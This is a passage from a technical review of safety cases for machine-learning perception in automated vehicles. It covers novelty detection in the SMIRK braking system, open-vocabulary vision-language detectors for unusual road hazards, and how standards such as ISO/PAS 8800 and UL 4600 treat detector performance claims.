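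For unknown unknowns, the developer has no evidence that the pictures are representative, so the trust is zero and the opinion is 100% uncertainty. But subjective logic also assigns every opinion an expected value, which without evidence equals the base rate, often set at 0.5. A developer who entered 0.5 for e would meet the target with o at 0.003 and a perfect component, despite having no evidence about the detector. An assessor should therefore use the belief, which is zero here, rather than the expected value.

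Combining several opinions can also create false confidence. According to *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), two opinions are independent only if their evidence doesn't overlap. If two teams each report 190 successes on the same 200 pictures and the developer combines the reports as independent, the uncertainty halves even though no new pictures were tested.

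### Evidence from the road

A developer can measure performance separately for each set of driving conditions and claim credit only for those it has data on. An uncertainty wrapper, which Kläs helped to develop, does this with a second model built around the original one. It groups inputs by factors such as rain or darkness and gives each group an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen confidence level. For example, if the original model makes no errors on 3,000 test pictures taken in heavy rain, the limit for heavy rain is 0.1% at 95% confidence. A car can slow down when the limit for its current conditions is too high.

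The wrapper also estimates the chance that the car is out of scope. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) again uses a GPS position as its example. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) also uses location, and notes that developers have to select suitable factors for each task. A factor that nobody selected has no effect on the estimate.

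*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) combines this approach with subjective logic and field data. The component runs in shadow mode, processing real traffic without influencing the car. The developer divides the ODD into situations, such as a windy, rainy night, and keeps a separate opinion for each. If the component fails in 50 of 10,000 cases on clear days and in 4 of 20 on rainy nights, the overall failure rate of 0.5% hides both the 20% rate on rainy nights and the small number of cases behind that 20%.

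Herd and colleagues tested this method on artificial data and on an object detector for road scenes. It needs a complete list of situations, and each situation should have a roughly constant failure rate. If "flooded lane" isn't on the list, the method counts floods as ordinary rain, where thousands of successes on wet roads outweigh a few failures in deep water.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) presents a conformal safety monitor that predicts collisions up to five time steps ahead, and compares two kinds of guarantee. The first is slightly stronger but holds only if conditions stay within a fixed statistical distance of the calibration data. The second holds for any change in conditions because the monitor keeps adjusting to what it observes. This second kind generally applies to the average over a long run, so it doesn't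 rule out a miss the first time a car meets a flood.

The developer can also update the safety case while the cars are in service. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, do this for a component that detects traffic cones. In its original test, the component found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.7%. In a simulator, they then checked for each image whether the share of missed cones exceeded a limit. Confidence in the component grows slowly while the share stays below the limit and drops immediately when the share exceeds it.

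The exact position of every cone is available in the simulator but not on the road. If a developer used novelty alarms as the warning sign instead, a detector that missed every flood would produce no violations, and confidence in the safety case would keep rising.

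## What did one complete published safety case do with its novelty detector?

SMIRK is an experimental system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believe it is the first fully open safety case for a machine-learning component in a driver-assistance system. Without its novelty detector, SMIRK would have failed one of its own requirements. The article appeared in *Software Quality Journal* in 2023, so its results don't represent the best current detectors, but readers can follow the argument from the top claim down to individual test results.

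### A country road with one pedestrian

SMIRK exists only in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a driving simulator used in industry. SMIRK is a level 1 system, so a human drives and it can only brake. The ODD is a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

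When the radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a neural network that draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian. If it draws one, an autoencoder reconstructs the contents of the box, and a large reconstruction error means the object is unfamiliar. SMIRK then applies simple rules, for example that a pedestrian can't be in mid-air, and brakes only if the object passes all these checks.

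A novelty alarm in SMIRK therefore prevents braking and leaves the driver in control, whereas the alarms in the earlier examples made the car slow down or stop. If the autoencoder raises a false alarm about a real pedestrian, SMIRK doesn't brake for that person. The autoencoder also can't help when YOLOv5s fails to detect an unfamiliar pedestrian, because it only checks the parts of the image that YOLOv5s has put in a box.

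Ignoring an unfamiliar object is acceptable only if someone or something else deals with it. Borg and colleagues rely on the driver and assume the car has other assistance systems, such as one for large animals. A robotaxi has no driver, so this part of the argument would not work for it.

### From the top claim to the autoencoder

The team followed the SOTIF process and AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning. In its hazard analysis, the team identified two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, but the driver can still brake. It might also brake hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking, and the driver can't counteract that.

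The top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component, which includes YOLOv5s and the autoencoder, meets its safety requirements within the ODD. The claim covers two requirements, one for each danger. The first is to identify pedestrians in time. The second, which the autoencoder is included to meet, is to "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". Henriksson and colleagues had called for such a requirement in 2019.

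The evidence directly under the second requirement is the design of the autoencoder and its rules, but the design doesn't show that they work. The test results support a claim in another branch of the argument, that the component meets its requirements on data not used in its development. The autoencoder appears again in the branch on operation, as the way to monitor for bad inputs and respond to them.

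Under the two numerical limits that matter most here, YOLOv5s and the autoencoder together must produce false detections in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

The second requirement covers any false detection that is unlike the training data, including things nobody thought of. The evidence comes from five shapes.

### Choosing the threshold with cylinders

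Borg and colleagues took eight people and five basic shapes from the simulator's catalogue and divided them among three data sets:

- The development data contained three people and the cylinder.
- The internal test data contained two other people, the sphere and the cone.
- The data for the independent test contained a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, the cube and the pyramid.

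The safety case set the autoencoder's threshold at a reconstruction error of 0.004, which rejected about as many validation images as there were outliers in the validation set. The outliers were cylinders, which made up 0.23% of the development data. If cylinders made up the same share of the 27,843 validation images, the threshold was based on about 64 images of a single shape.

The cylinders also influenced the design. The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image, which looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the background obscured the shapes. They then tried three ways of cropping the image to the detected object and kept the one that worked best. At close range, the autoencoder still couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. All these decisions depended on a known unknown, and the team might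 have kept the whole image if they had tuned the detector to other novelties.

### Results on the other four shapes

The table gives results for objects within 80 metres. A false detection can also be a badly placed box around a real person, in which case braking would be correct.

| | Internal test | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| False detections without the autoencoder | 444 (0.42% of images) | 330 (0.21%) |
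| False detections with the autoencoder | 13 (0.012%) | 23 (0.015%) |
| Correctly detected people whom the autoencoder rejected | 20 images | 2,762 images |

Adding the autoencoder brings SMIRK from above the 0.1% limit in both tests to well below it. The autoencoder rejected every shape that YOLOv5s had mistaken for a person, and the remaining false detections are all images of people.

The autoencoder rejected more than 700 pictures of shapes within 80 metres, but the pictures show only four objects in at most 80 simulated crossings. They are therefore not independent samples of unfamiliar objects, and the rule of three can't be used to put the miss rate below 0.5%. If the four shapes were a random sample of all kinds of object, rejecting all four would show, with 95% confidence, only that the autoencoder rejects more than 47% of kinds, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. Even this is generous,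 because the team picked the shapes from a catalogue. The cube may also not have tested the autoencoder much, since Borg and colleagues mention only pyramids and children among the false detections in the independent test.

The independent testers came from a different company than the model's developers, and their data was not used in its development. This makes the results more credible for cubes and pyramids but doesn't extend them to other objects, because the testers worked with the same catalogue.

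### The construction worker

The share of correctly detected people that the autoencoder rejected was about 90 times as high in the independent test as in the internal one. The breakdown by sex and age shows that the difference came mainly from the construction worker, who appears in 2,546 of the 2,762 rejected images. The child appears in 203 and the businesswoman in 13. None of the three was in the training data, but the worker evidently looked least like the people who were.

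In one sense, the autoencoder worked correctly, because the worker was unfamiliar. But it can't tell an unfamiliar person from an unfamiliar object, and SMIRK should brake for the person.

Its rejections raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, which is still below the 7% limit. The miss rate was higher for the worker. All three people went through the same 616 scenarios, so about a third of the 87,000 pedestrian images within 50 metres, or 29,000, should show him. All the rejections happened within that distance, so SMIRK missed him in about 9% of these images, which would break the limit if it applied to each person separately. Borg and colleagues checked the miss rate separately for the child (0.81%) but not for the worker, although they also require SMIRK to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance.

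SMIRK also keeps treating an object as unfamiliar after rejecting it once. This stops a cone from triggering the brakes in a later image, but a single false alarm can disable braking for a pedestrian for the rest of the encounter. Averaging over several images, as in the earlier examples, would reduce this risk.

The problem did not show up when the team tested the whole system. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with shapes. These were again spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, so the system tests included no new kind of unfamiliar object.

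### What the simulator leaves out

Borg and colleagues concede that the simulator particularly limits the value of their non-pedestrian examples. Nothing appears on the simulated road unless someone scripts it, and apart from moving clouds the scene hardly varies. They regard it as an open question how developers who use simulated data should specify such examples.

This limitation also makes the argument stronger within SMIRK's own world. If the five shapes are the only objects other than people that can appear, the team has tested them all. Unknown unsafe scenarios could still arise from untested combinations of distance, speed and angle, but not from an object that nobody thought of. On a real country road, the same results would cover only a tiny part of the objects that might appear.

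The published ODD allows no objects except the pedestrian, but the data specification treats the shapes as objects that can appear within the ODD. Read strictly, the ODD excludes the shapes, so the tests with shapes would provide no evidence about SMIRK's safety within it.

The team also gave every shape the same simple radar signature and acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the system results. It did not systematically analyse how the safety case would carry over to a real car, but it expects the parts on data and deployment to change most.

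The safety case covers only the challenges that machine learning adds. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, assumes the rest of the development meets ISO 26262 and forbids using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Borg and colleagues evaluated the safety case through workshops and the journal's peer review, which are much weaker than the check an assessor would make before a company sold such a system. They also removed most traces of which partner did what, because the companies worried about liability, and they accept that this weakens the work.

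### Adding a hay bale

If the team wants to allow hay bales on the road, it first has to add them to the ODD and decide whether leaving the driver to brake for them is acceptable. Then it has to put the bales in one of the three data sets.

If the bales go into the development data, YOLOv5s can learn that they aren't people. But the validation data would then contain more outliers, so the team's rule would probably give a different threshold, and the team would have to repeat the tests with all the other shapes and people. If the bales go into the independent test instead, they become a fifth shape for testing the autoencoder. A success would raise the lower limit calculated above from 47% to 55%.

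Adding bales would also require more system tests. The team had 324 possible combinations of object, position, distance and speeds, and chose 13 scenarios that covered every pair of values. With bales there would be 405 combinations, and the team would need at least 15 scenarios, since each of five objects has to appear at each of three distances.

If the autoencoder accepts the bale as familiar, SMIRK may brake for it. The team could lower the threshold, but the autoencoder would then also reject more people, and it already rejects the construction worker too often.

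The autoencoder does, however, have to accept a new kind of pedestrian, such as someone with a large umbrella. The team could add umbrellas to the training data, but an autoencoder that learns to rebuild umbrellas might also rebuild a cone well enough to accept it.

This work starts only after somebody has thought of bales or umbrellas. If nobody has considered a bale lying on the road, the safety case looks no less complete for the omission. The team can test whether SMIRK rejects a given object, but those tests can't support the broader claim that it rejects anything unlike its training data.

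### Later work by the same group

Socha, Borg and Henriksson released the system in *SMIRK* as software that other researchers can use to study testing and safety arguments. The group then used public recordings of real traffic instead of simulated shapes in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*.

Jens Henriksson, who designed SMIRK's novelty detector, included both studies in his doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023). He recommends judging a detector by the trade-off between risk and coverage. The developer varies the threshold and plots the error rate on the accepted inputs against the share of inputs accepted. For SMIRK, a separate curve for each person would have revealed the problem with the construction worker, since the detector would have rejected many more images of him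 than of the others at the same threshold.

The thesis concludes that such detectors can reduce the effect of unfamiliar inputs, but that nobody should use deep learning in a safety-critical system if its performance can't be ensured. Henriksson leaves two tasks for future work: testing detectors in more real-world scenarios and working out how a detector can be part of a safety argument.

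## Do open-vocabulary vision-language models shrink the unknown region?

A vision-language model learns from web-scale collections of images and text, which show far more kinds of things than any driving dataset. An open-vocabulary detector builds on such a model to look for whatever the user names in a text prompt, so an engineer can ask for "horse-drawn carriage" without collecting pictures of one. *2COOOL* (2025), the description of a research workshop on unusual road hazards, suggests that models with this broad knowledge might identify objects that nobody labelled in driving data.

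A developer could use this to make the ambitious claim that Area 3 should contain few remaining scenarios in which the car misjudges what is in front of it. The argument is that the web has pictures of almost anything that could turn up on a road, including turbine blades, carnival floats and flooded streets, so hardly anything on the road would be new to a perception model trained on all of them.

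Open-vocabulary models have an advantage over older ones. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues tested several detectors on 179 street photographs that each show one lost object, such as a toy (*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, 2025). Faster R-CNN, a conventional detector with a fixed list of classes, found 37 of the objects. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, found 154 with only the prompt "object".

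### How a prompt becomes a detection

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. During training, the embeddings of an image and its own caption move closer together, while those of mismatched pairs move apart. The model measures how well an image embedding a fits a text embedding b by their cosine similarity:

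cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

To classify an image, the developer writes a list of prompts. The model calculates the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each prompt embedding, multiplies each similarity by a constant learned in training, and applies the softmax function to the results.

Suppose the constant is 100, the prompts are "car", "truck" and "pedestrian", and the picture shows a wind turbine blade on a trailer. If the similarities are 0.22, 0.26 and 0.18, the model classifies the picture as a truck with a probability of 98%. If the developer then adds the prompt "wind turbine blade", which has a similarity of 0.30, without changing the networks or the picture, the probability of "wind turbine blade" is 98% and that of "truck" falls to 2%.

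An open-vocabulary detector does this for many regions of an image and draws a box wherever a prompt scores above a threshold. With only the first three prompts, it could label the blade as part of a truck, or it could give all three prompts low scores and draw no box.

The training data may contain thousands of pictures of turbine blades, but this detector can't report one unless somebody put it on the list. That makes the blade a known unknown. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) shows how specific such a list can become. One of its prompts for an open-vocabulary detector was "a buckboard wagon traveling on a public road alongside vehicles", so whoever wrote it had already thought of the wagon.

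### Miller and colleagues on missing prompts

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested how six classifiers, including CLIP, behave when the correct class name is missing from their prompts. They ran each classifier twice on 50,000 photographs from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, first with all 1,000 class names as prompts and then with each photograph's correct name removed. Every answer in the second round was therefore wrong, and a useful model would have given these answers low scores.

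In the first round, CLIP classified 31,023 photographs correctly. We can calculate from the published precision that a threshold that keeps 95% of these correct answers also lets through about 34,300 of the 50,000 wrong ones. As a novelty detector, CLIP would have a detection rate of 31% at a false alarm rate of 5%, with false alarms counted only among the familiar photographs it classified correctly. LanguageBind, the best of the six, would have a detection rate of 47%.

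Miller and colleagues also tested seven open-vocabulary detectors on 4,952 photographs of everyday scenes. When the list left out the names of the objects in each photograph, the detectors still drew between 20 and 300 boxes per image on average. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct boxes from the first round, at best one accepted box in five was correct.

One possible remedy is to add meaningless prompts, such as "braxl", to stand for "none of these", and count an image as unknown if it matches one of them best. Adding 2,500 such prompts reduced the wrong answers of a classifier called ImageBind from 50,000 to 22,872, but also lowered its accuracy on familiar photographs from 76.8% to 68.4%.

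They then tried random points in the embedding space instead of strings. With 100 of these, the detector Detic made none of its previous 495,200 errors, but it kept only 371 of its 14,670 correct detections. Another detector, OV-DETR, made 76% fewer errors and lost only 7% of its correct detections, but it still made about 72 errors per image.

Putting every noun in the dictionary on the list could make the classifiers worse, because each extra name is another possible wrong answer. When Miller and colleagues added more and more nouns related to the ImageNet classes, the classifiers became worse both at naming familiar things and at rejecting things not on the list.

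These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the photographs show everyday objects rather than road hazards, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Any model that has to choose between prompts still has the problem of the finite list.

### Tests on road hazards

For *OpenAD*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 2,000 scenes from five public driving datasets and labelled 6,597 unusual objects in them, such as open manhole covers, cement blocks and tangled wires. They gave the open-vocabulary detectors that need a list of class names the ordinary ones from all five datasets, plus two catch-all prompts, "object that affects traffic" and "others".

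Six conventional detectors trained on nuScenes, one of the five datasets, had a recall of zero on object categories missing from its training data. The best open-vocabulary detector, YOLO-World, had an average recall of 10%.

An object counted as found only if the box was accurate and the label closely matched the correct name. An accurate box around a manhole cover, but labeled "others", would probably have counted as a miss, so 10% likely understates how often the detector located an object. But this scoring rule is a fair test of the claim that these models can name whatever lies on the road.

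A car maker can combine an open-vocabulary detector with a conventional one. When Xia and colleagues did this with YOLO-World and a strong conventional detector, recall on familiar categories rose from 19% to 47%, but recall on the missing categories stayed at 10%.

If naming specific objects is too hard, the developer can use only a general prompt and have the car avoid whatever matches it. *VLA-R* (2025) reports that an outdoor robot given the prompt "obstacle" picked out bricks, stone structures and stump-like shapes that it had not been taught, but it doesn't give a detection rate for them. For the street photographs used by Mütze and colleagues, the table shows how many of the 179 lost objects two detectors found with different general prompts.

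| Prompt | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|
| "object" | 22 | 154 |
| "object", "animal" and "person" | 84 | 167 |
| "object on the street" | 133 | 162 |
| "obstacle on the street" | 9 | 118 |
| "something on the street" | 40 | 100 |

Replacing "object" with "obstacle" in the prompt cut YOLO-World's result from 133 to 9. The score threshold was the same for all prompts, so a separate threshold for each might have recovered some of the loss. Grounding DINO was less sensitive to the wording, but it drew between 9 and 14 other boxes per photograph. Some of these probably surround real things, such as parked cars, that weren't the test's target.

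The researchers also used an image generator to paint more than 7,100 strange objects into the same street scenes. Whatever the object was, the detectors kept missing it in the same few scenes and almost never missed it in most of the others. An object's location mattered more than its type. This is a problem for the claim about Area 3, because adding more kinds of object to the training data wouldn't obviously prevent such misses.

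### Novelty scores built on CLIP

A developer can also use CLIP to calculate a novelty score. The simplest version uses prompts only for familiar things and treats an image as novel if even the best match has a low softmax probability, so nobody has to name the novelty in advance. But this score had a detection rate of only 31% in the calculation above. Raw cosine similarity did worse, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.80 for the softmax score.

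Another version adds names of novel things to the list of class names and flags as novel anything whose best match is one of the added names. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) does this for every pixel of a street image, adding 150 concepts to the 19 classes of a standard street dataset.

The model can flag an object as novel even if it gives the object the wrong name. If the additional concepts include "surfboard" and the model assigns this name to the turbine blade, the pixels still count as novel. If it calls the blade a truck or a pole, which are among the 19 familiar classes, there is no alarm. A long list can therefore catch some things that nobody thought of, but the developer can't tell from the list how many.

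A third approach is to prompt the model about hazards instead of objects. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, score each camera image against a prompt such as "a hazard in the roadway ahead" and against one such as "normal driving scene", and use the difference between the two scores as the hazard signal. They use a general hazard prompt and prompts for seven types of hazard, including animals, road debris and low visibility.

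Greer and colleagues took their hazard clips from *COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 200 dashcam videos for testing systems on hazards outside the usual classes, such as kangaroos, plastic bags and smoke. They added recordings of normal driving and compared three rules for raising an alarm.

| Rule | Hazard clips with an alarm | Normal clips without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
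| At least one of the seven types | 96% | 34% |
| At least one type or the general prompt | 99% | 34% |
| The general prompt and at least one type | 92% | 70% |

The results in the first column are weaker than they look. An alarm at any point in a hazard clip counted as a success, even if something harmless set it off. The second rule also raised an alarm in 66% of the normal clips, so some of its 99% is probably coincidence. The third rule's result is more convincing, but if a normal clip lasts 30 seconds, alarms in 30% of them mean at least 36 false alarms an hour. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the same clips they tested on, so the results on new clips may be worse.

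The signal was best for low visibility, which affects the whole image, and weak for road debris. Greer and colleagues suggest that small objects disappear when CLIP shrinks the image. The wording of the prompts also mattered. For construction zones, they first compared "road work ahead" with "a road with nothing unusual". When they changed the pair to "construction zone" and "a clear lane with no hazard", the overall score fell from 0.56 to 0.31.

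### Models that describe a scene without a list

Some newer models generate the names themselves, so they don't need a list of prompts. This answers the objection about missing prompts, since such a model could output "wind turbine blade" even if nobody at the company had thought of one.

Xia and colleagues tested two such detectors, GenerateU and VL-SAM. Their average recall on the categories missing from nuScenes was 7% and 5%, compared with 10% for YOLO-World with its list. In a later test that located objects in three dimensions with cameras and LiDAR, a system based on GenerateU scored 17% on scenes from the other four datasets, compared with 14% for one based on YOLO-World. Most of the misses therefore remain when the list is removed.

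A model that writes freely can also describe things that aren't there. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, asked 12 vision-language models questions about traffic scenes, then repeated them with a black image. On multiple-choice questions about what is happening around the car, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with the picture and 59.5% with the black image. Guessing would give about 33%, and people who could see the picture scored 93.3%.

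The questions gave clues by including the object's position and the camera that showed it. Not every model ignored the image to this extent. The largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5% when the image was black. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

The test still shows that a plausible description of a street isn't evidence that the model used the camera image. Xie and colleagues also found that the models rarely mentioned that an image was degraded unless the question mentioned it. If a car used such a model as its novelty alarm and the camera failed, the model might keep describing ordinary traffic. Developers should include black and mismatched images in their tests and check that the answers change.

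### From a name to a manoeuvre

Even if the model correctly identifies a mattress on the road, the planning software still has to decide whether to drive over it, steer around it or brake hard with another car close behind. Engineers have already programmed responses to cars and pedestrians, but they can't do this for every label a model might produce.

*VOLA* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) predicts what each part of an image means for driving instead of naming the objects in it. Its model gives every pixel one of seven ranks for how suitable it is to drive on and one of five for how serious a collision would be. The collision ranks, from least to most serious, are nothing to hit, light obstacles, heavy structures, vehicles, and unprotected people and animals. The ranks are meant to cover any object, including one that nobody has thought of.

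The system was trained on 3,752 images from a driving simulator and tested on real photographs of unusual objects, such as animals and lost cargo. Its mean recall for the correct collision rank was 69.4%, compared with 57.1% for the best system without a language component and 53.9% for the best vision-language model that needed prompts. These results support the idea that web-scale training helps with unfamiliar objects, although the system still assigned many pixels the wrong rank.

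This system might also fail in a flood. The lane ranks in its training data come from the simulator's road map and traffic lights, so the model can't learn from those labels that a flooded lane is less suitable than a dry one. The developers would have to think of flooded lanes and add them.

General knowledge about a scene doesn't automatically improve driving. Greer and colleagues fed embeddings from CLIP and a second large image model into a system that plans the car's path. The path's average error over five seconds rose by 30%, and human raters also preferred the paths planned without the embeddings. The researchers suggest that an embedding of the whole scene lacks the exact positions a planner needs. Other ways of connecting the image models to the planner might work better.

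A larger collection of pictures can still leave gaps, like the missed traffic sign in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, and a car can still respond wrongly to something it has recognised, as in the San Antonio flood.

### When the test pictures may be in the training data

Testing a novelty detector usually requires knowing which images are new to the model. A developer can check this for a model trained on its own driving data, but often can't for a vision-language model trained on the web, because the training data is enormous and the company that built the model may not have published it.

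The exact test photographs may have been in the training data, since public benchmarks are on the web. Even if they weren't, the training data probably contained other pictures of the same objects. Kangaroos, which appear in the dashcam videos, are rare in driving datasets but common on the web. A good result on them shows that the model can transfer what it learned from web pictures to the road, which is useful. It doesn't show how the model responds to something absent from both driving datasets and the web.

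Suppose a model flags 190 of 200 test objects, a detection rate of 95%. It flags 179 of the 180 objects that are common on the web, but only 11 of the 20 that are rare, or 55%. A developer who can't search the training data doesn't know which objects belong to which group, so they see only the overall rate.

Miller and colleagues avoid this problem by counting an object as unknown if its name is missing from the prompts, regardless of what the model trained on. Their method is a fair test of the prompt list. But the models had probably trained on many pictures of these "unknown" objects, so they could do worse on objects that are new to them.

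Generated pictures help only partly. Mütze and colleagues generated each object from up to four random words, so these exact pictures can't have been in the detectors' training data. But the image generator was trained on a huge collection of pictures, and each word names an existing concept. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed 16% of the generated objects and 14% of the real ones.

The company's own recordings are a better source of test data if they were made after the model's training data was collected. The model can't have been trained on them, although its web data will still include most of the kinds of objects they show. The developer should measure whether the model overlooked something the car had to react to, rather than novelty, because reviewers of a random sample can judge such misses but not what is new to an open-vocabulary model.

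### In the car or in the logs

A model that writes descriptions may be too slow for use in a moving car. Greer and colleagues point out that large language models can take too long to run at the same rate as the planner. They describe a design in which the language model runs less often and passes hints to a faster planner. Computing a CLIP score is quicker because it doesn't require generating text.

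In the earlier example, a car approaching deep water at 40 mph stopped two metres short. If the model takes one more second to write its description, the car travels another 18 metres before it brakes, and enters the water at about 25 mph.

If the model reports an object that isn't there, a moving car can stop unnecessarily. Sensitivity to wording is easier to control, because engineers can freeze the prompts before release. The prompts are then part of the tested software, like the threshold. If somebody later changes "object" to "obstacle", the old detection rate no longer applies.

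These weaknesses matter less when engineers use the model to search recordings, because they can wait a minute for a description and a reviewer can discard an invented object. To build their benchmark, Xia and colleagues used a multimodal language model to pick out scenes with unusual objects from the five datasets, and people then checked its choices. Each of the resulting 2,000 scenes contains at least one unusual object that the original datasets had left unlabelled.

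The final version of the model named about 90% of the objects correctly. The researchers found that such models had difficulty identifying open manholes and fallen wires, which are both dangerous. A search that relies on the model's names for objects could miss the scenes that matter most. People checked only the scenes the model selected, so the result also doesn't show how many unusual scenes it missed.

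How much review time a search saves depends on how many false alarms it raises. Suppose a company has a million clips, 100 of which show a hazard, and searches them with the strictest of the three alarm rules above. If the rule performs as well as it did in the test, it finds 92 of the 100. It also flags about 300,000 normal clips, which take 2,500 hours to review at half a minute each, compared with more than 8,300 hours for all the clips. Engineers with less time could start with the highest-scoring clips.

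Vision-language models are even more useful once the company has found a new danger. After one car encounters the turbine blade, an engineer can search all the old recordings for "long load extending behind a trailer". The software calculates each stored image's embedding only once and compares these embeddings with each new phrase. The engineer can try ten wordings, which reduces the risk of missing relevant clips because of a poorly chosen phrase. People can also add to the list of phrases after every discovery, so its finite length is much less of a problem.

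Greer and Trivedi (2024), cited by AlShami and colleagues, used language embeddings to find novel scenes for active learning, in which the developer selects the most informative recordings for labelling and training. The purpose is the same as in the search for turbine blades, but here the software proposes the scenes.

### The part of the claim that holds

Web-scale training reduces the number of objects that are unfamiliar to the perception model. If the car also responds safely, some scenarios that nobody at the company has thought of move from Area 3 to Area 4. The tests on lost objects and on collision ranks make this plausible, but they don't include the car's response.

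The claim that open-vocabulary models shrink the unknown region fails if it depends on counting the model's training data as the developer's knowledge. If the car would hit a turbine blade and nobody at the company knows that, the scenario is in Area 3, even if the model was trained on many pictures of blades.

Searching the logs strengthens the safety case because the developer can list the hazardous scenarios that the search found. To claim that little risk remains in the scenarios it missed, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on what the model flagged, such as a long test drive without hazardous behaviour or a random sample of unflagged clips.

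## How do standards, regulators and assessors treat claims about a detector's performance?

An assessor who finds a 95% detection rate in a safety case has no official pass mark to compare it with. Under the main standards and regulations for automated cars, the developer has to argue that the whole vehicle is safe. The developer also has to show what a novelty detector contributes to that argument, a claim the assessor then decides whether to accept.

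### Requirements and guidance

In an ISO standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Normative annexes are binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, while informative annexes only give guidance. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448 puts its section on machine learning in an informative annex, next to guidance on maps and driving policy, but covers the evaluation of residual risk from unknown scenarios in the main text. A developer therefore has to evaluate that risk but can decide whether to use a novelty detector in the evaluation. Henriksson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that a detector should be required, but the standard does not require one.

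ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, the provisional form in which ISO 21448 also first appeared, and it supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Scholz and colleagues list novelty detection, robustness tests and checks against the ODD among its additions to verification and validation. The developer has to keep monitoring the AI system after release.

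Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) add in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that ISO/PAS 8800 requires a new approval before a modified AI system goes back into operation. This requirement matters because detection rates can change considerably when a developer retrains the perception network.

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives an overview of how to develop and validate automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4. It is a technical specification rather than a full international standard, and it mainly offers guidance.

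Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. The standard covers autonomous products, including driverless cars, and is built around the safety case. It lists many topics that the developer has to address or justify omitting, and it calls for an independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe a technology or a level of performance, so a developer can conform with a detector that catches 60% of novel objects if the rest of the safety case accounts for the other 40%.

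AMLAS, the University of York method that the SMIRK team followed, is guidance too. It has six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it, and provides a template for the argument at each stage. Runtime monitoring fits best in the deployment stage, because the developer has to consider how the rest of the system copes with the component's errors.

### From a hazard to a requirement

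Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm give an example of how a developer could apply ISO/PAS 8800. In it, a level 2 system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway, it may offer this feature where it doesn't work properly, and the car could leave its lane and crash.

They turn this hazard into requirements for the software that checks whether the car is inside its ODD. The software has to be right at least 99% of the time in normal conditions, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It also has to calculate a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

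If each score counts as a classification, the software makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and an accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 mistakes. The other limit allows only one mistake in ten hours, so a developer who reported only that the software had reached 99% could be far from meeting it.

The developer then tests whether the whole system meets a risk target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If it doesn't, the developer tightens the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

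This requirement is a useful model for claims about a novelty detector because it specifies a threshold, a response and a time limit for that response. But the figures are the researchers' illustrations and don't come from ISO/PAS 8800. The example also starts with an identified hazard and a boundary that can be drawn on a map. The same procedure can't produce a detection rate for unknown unknowns, because there is no identified hazard to start from.

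### European and UN approval

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a fully automated vehicle. According to its recitals, EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires documents showing that the automated driving system (ADS) is free of unreasonable safety risks "in the relevant scenarios and during the ADS lifetime". Under an amendment that the European Commission (2026) adopted in March, national approval authorities or their technical services carry out the assessment. Technical services are testing organisations that the authorities designate, including several of the German TÜV companies.

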